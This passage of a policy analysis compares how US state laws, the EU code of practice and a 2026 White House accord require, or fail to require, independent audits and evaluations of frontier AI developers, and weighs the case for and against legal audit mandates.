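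Redactions need not lower the level of assurance if the evaluator can choose and test the evidence, state its conclusion freely and warn readers when a redaction makes the report misleading. Auditors of company accounts also keep most of their evidence private, and investors see little more than the conclusion. But investors can also rely on regulators to inspect the auditors' files. Nobody yet has the job of inspecting METR's or Apollo's files, so the more a developer redacts, the more the public has to rely on the evaluator's reputation.

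## Laws and pledges that call for outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators and could have chosen none, though a law could take that choice away. California and New York have passed laws on the safety of advanced AI that require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice and a pledge that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commit signatories to using outside evaluators, but a developer can decline to sign either.

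| | SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | EU code, safety chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | SB 53 in force since January 1, 2026; RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Voluntary |
| Who | Mainly developers of very large models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Signatories with the most advanced models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
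| Outside check | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Required, with two exceptions | Pledged |
| Claim to check | Left to the developer | How dangerous the model is | Whether safeguards work as intended |
| Who checks | Left to the developer | Qualified independent evaluators | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| Access | Not specified | Enough to do the tests properly | Not specified |
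| Publication | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries, when needed to reduce risk | Nothing required |
| After a failure | Fines of up to $1 million in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No legal penalty |

### A duty to disclose in California and New York

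The California law, archived online in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so.

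This kind of disclosure has some value because it lets customers and investors compare developers, and few companies would want to report that they used no outside evaluators. But a developer doesn't have to disclose what access the evaluators had or how thorough their work was, so it could describe three weeks of tests through a public interface in much the same words as six months of work inside the company.

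New York's law is almost the same as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in the two laws as identical. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Under the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also pay for a new state office that oversees the law. The office may consider requiring more reporting and publication, so it might be able to make developers disclose the scope of outside checks. The act does not explicitly authorize it to order an audit.

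California and New York both considered requiring audits and dropped the idea. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required outside auditors to check each developer's compliance with its own safety rules every year from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The late start was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. Earlier drafts of New York's law also included an audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

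Under the laws, either state can fine a large developer that breaks the promises in its published framework. If Anthropic's framework said that METR would review every Risk Report, skipping a review would be a violation. Anthropic has instead committed to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside reviews, which is much harder to break. Developers can change their frameworks at any time, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

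The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with the law by publishing a framework that commits it to almost nothing. The group also expects California to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases, because nobody outside a company has to verify that it keeps its commitments.

The size of the fines makes this problem worse. What a developer can expect to pay for a violation is:

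expected fine = chance that the state discovers the violation × fine

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so if the state discovers one violation in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the cheapest AI audit would cost at least three times as much. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was roughly $34 billion, or $1 million about every 12 minutes. An audit would raise the chance of discovery, but with fines this low, most of the deterrent would have to come from bad publicity. California has one advantage over New York in discovering violations, because SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks and report a violation to the attorney general. New York's final act has no such protection.

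Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This exception gives developers a reason to buy a light check. If the reviewer found nothing wrong, the report could help the developer defend a false statement in court, even if the reviewer had little chance of discovering the truth.

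### The EU code and its two exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show that they do. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, and developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to only a few companies.

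Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for severe risks, in addition to doing their own tests. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that there had been talk of removing this requirement before the final version. The evaluators should have enough access, information and time to test the model properly. Signatories can forgo independent evaluators in two situations.

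The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the code's process. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison depends partly on the two models' performance on benchmarks. This avoids unnecessary work when a developer releases a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, so if its tests miss a dangerous new ability, possibly no outsider will look for it either. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to use lighter checks for less capable models has the same weakness.

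The second exception applies when the developer has searched early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It then has to treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. However, a developer could discourage evaluators from accepting the job by offering too little time or insisting on strict confidentiality.

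The evaluators test the model itself, which goes further than a light check of documents. But the code does not set a level of assurance or the wording of their conclusion, and they examine how dangerous the model is, not whether the company follows its safety framework. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for more detailed guidance on outside evaluations in later versions, including legal protection for evaluators.

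Regulators see more of the results than the public does. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it has to publish summaries only when needed to reduce risk, and not for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and they can be much larger than in the United States. At Anthropic's current revenue, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be more than $1 billion. But the fine is for breaking the AI Act, so a developer that skipped an outside evaluation could still argue that it met the Act's requirements by other means.

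### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
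4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The phrase "as intended" limits what the auditor has to find out. Suppose a company designs a monitor to read one in ten of its agents' sessions, and the monitor does that. An auditor could pass it as operating as intended, even though nobody looks at the other 90%. Judging whether one in ten is enough would take an adequacy review, which the accord doesn't mention.

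A company faces no consequences for ignoring the accord. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator objects that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers, and would have insisted on "will" or "shall". The negotiator used to draft security agreements with foreign investors, which by law have to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the companies also state near the end of the accord that they are committed to these steps, but firmer wording would not make the accord enforceable.

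According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, which methods auditors should use, or what they should report. The companies don't have to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

### The December deadlines

On December 3, 2026, the companies and the government agreed on dates. SpaceX took part as the owner of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the full list. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The agreement sets no deadline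 for the auditor to finish.

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to test against, and it writes those standards itself. An auditor who signs a contract in December may therefore not know what the job involves, and the company could later choose standards that it already meets.

The board committee may also meet too early to learn much from the auditor. An auditor can report on whether controls are well designed on a particular day, or on whether they worked over a period, usually several months. If a company introduces new controls at the end of January and the auditor observes them for three months, a report on whether they worked can't arrive before May. In January the committee could get at most an opinion on the design, and would otherwise depend on what managers tell it.

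The auditor's task is unclear. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The last four words could describe the work of the team, the auditor or both. If the auditor helps run the monitoring, it becomes part of the system that an outsider should assess under the accord, and someone else would have to check its work.

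### Why "auditor" tells a reader so little

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same pledge with checks of very different rigour. Her firm would gain from stricter rules, but the argument is sound. The table shows two invented companies that both meet the December 31 deadline.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
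| Auditor | A firm that helped to design the controls | An accounting firm and an AI evaluator with no other work for the company |
| Scope | The public version of one model | All models, including those only employees use |
| Evidence | Policies and interviews over three weeks | Live records, random samples and staged attacks over six months |
| Conclusion | Nothing suggests that the controls failed | The controls worked throughout the period |
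| Publication | A statement that it has hired an auditor | The scope, the conclusion and any problems found |

Company A has bought limited assurance at best, from a firm with a reason not to criticise its own design. Company B has bought close to full assurance.

If a fifth of such claims are wrong, as in the earlier example of light and full checks, company A's claim still has an 11% chance of being wrong after a clean report, while company B's has a 1.2% chance. Someone who knows only that both companies hired an auditor and passed has to put the chance at about 6.4% for each. This makes company A look safer than it is and company B look more dangerous. Company B gets little credit for the better check unless it publishes the details, so it has less reason to pay for one.

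State law could make the pledge partly enforceable. If a company adds the audit to its published safety framework, California can fine it for failing to carry it out. A company that falsely announced a clean report could also break the ban on misleading statements. But a company that hired an auditor for a light check and announced only that it had done so would break neither law.

### American proposals for stronger checks

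As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring outside checks of AI developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sorts the many proposals into types, including private verifiers, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and evaluators based inside companies. Each type would settle some of the questions the accord leaves open.

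| Proposal | What it would settle | What it could leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | Who is qualified to check | Whether developers take part, and whether they choose lenient verifiers |
| An industry standards body | What a check has to include | Whether the companies make the standards too easy |
| Mandatory testing and evaluators inside companies | Whether every leading developer gets checked | Whether there are enough qualified evaluators |
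| The accord turned into law | Whether the pledge is enforceable | Everything that the accord does not define |

Andrew Freedman's plan is based on licensed verifiers, and the dispute over it is mostly about whether developers should choose who checks them. Some state legislators have preferred to require outside checks directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in November 2025 that members of both parties had introduced bills that included third-party audits in states such as Illinois and Michigan.

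Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. Common standards would do the most to solve the problem of companies A and B, because "auditor" would mean roughly the same thing at every company. The body's effectiveness would depend largely on its powers. FINRA, which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. A body that only published standards could do nothing about a developer that ignored them.

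Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which calls for the law to require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is the biggest difference from Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR, whose staff can only warn the company and the public. The wait would also give evaluators far more time than the three weeks METR had with GPT-5.

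David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Rules that cost millions of dollars to follow can protect a large company from smaller rivals. Lawmakers can limit this by exempting smaller developers, as California and New York did with their revenue threshold of $500 million. It is harder to prevent the largest developers from influencing what the evaluators test.

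Federal law could also replace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked advisers to draft a federal framework that would override many of them, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. The order didn't repeal SB 53, but by its own terms SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed the opposite approach, a federal framework built from recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026), *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied only the laws of California and New York, developers nationwide would have to disclose any outside checks they had, but wouldn't be required to have any.

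The same week, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan presented a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The first deadlines under the accord will have passed by then, so the task force could examine what kinds of auditors the companies hired.

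### The case for mandates

Most people who could die in an AI catastrophe have no contract with the developer, so a law is the main way they can demand an outside check. The case for a legal mandate is therefore stronger for catastrophic risk than for product reliability, which customers can ask the developer about.

A mandate would also cover developers that don't want to be checked. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, and any signatory can drop out. But a regulator would have to act against developers that failed to report, since many plants in Gujarat skipped even compulsory audits.

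Developers themselves could benefit, because a mandate would cover their rivals too and nobody would have to delay a model alone.

### The case against mandates

The most practical objection to compulsory audits is the shortage of evaluators. When California's legislators considered such audits in 2025, they thought the industry would need until 2030 to prepare. But the number of evaluators needed depends on what the law requires. Apollo's assessment of four claims at OpenAI will take about 500 working days. Doing the same once a year at all six companies that signed the accord would take 3,000 days, or about 14 people working full time. That seems feasible well before 2030, even though few people have the right skills. Auditing every risk at every developer before every release would take many times more people.

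Immature standards are harder to deal with. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know as notoriously difficult to construct. A law that specified today's tests could soon be out of date, while one that left the tests to developers would let them choose easy ones. Assurance for businesses that use AI has made some progress. Desai points to a new service that combines an accountant's report on a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. It is less clear what standard an auditor could use to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe is low enough.

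A badly designed mandate may also change little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that its scope appears to have been too narrow to affect employers' behaviour much. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or strongly influence it, so an employer can argue that its tool isn't covered.

The most worrying possibility is that a company uses a compulsory but superficial audit to reassure the public and defend itself in court, while legislators think they have dealt with the problem. British companies that bought audits only because they had to tended to buy cheaper ones. Starting with a light check and strengthening it later is also risky, since the EU abandoned its plan to strengthen the checks on sustainability reports.

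These objections are strongest against a law that simply requires "an audit" and weaker against a narrow mandate for the largest developers. Under such a mandate, an auditor the developer didn't choose would test whether the developer follows its own safety framework, then report to a regulator at a stated level of assurance. Auditors could start this work before anyone agrees on how to measure catastrophic risk. But the mandate would also give developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague, so lawmakers would have to set minimum commitments for the frameworks, which neither California nor New York has done.
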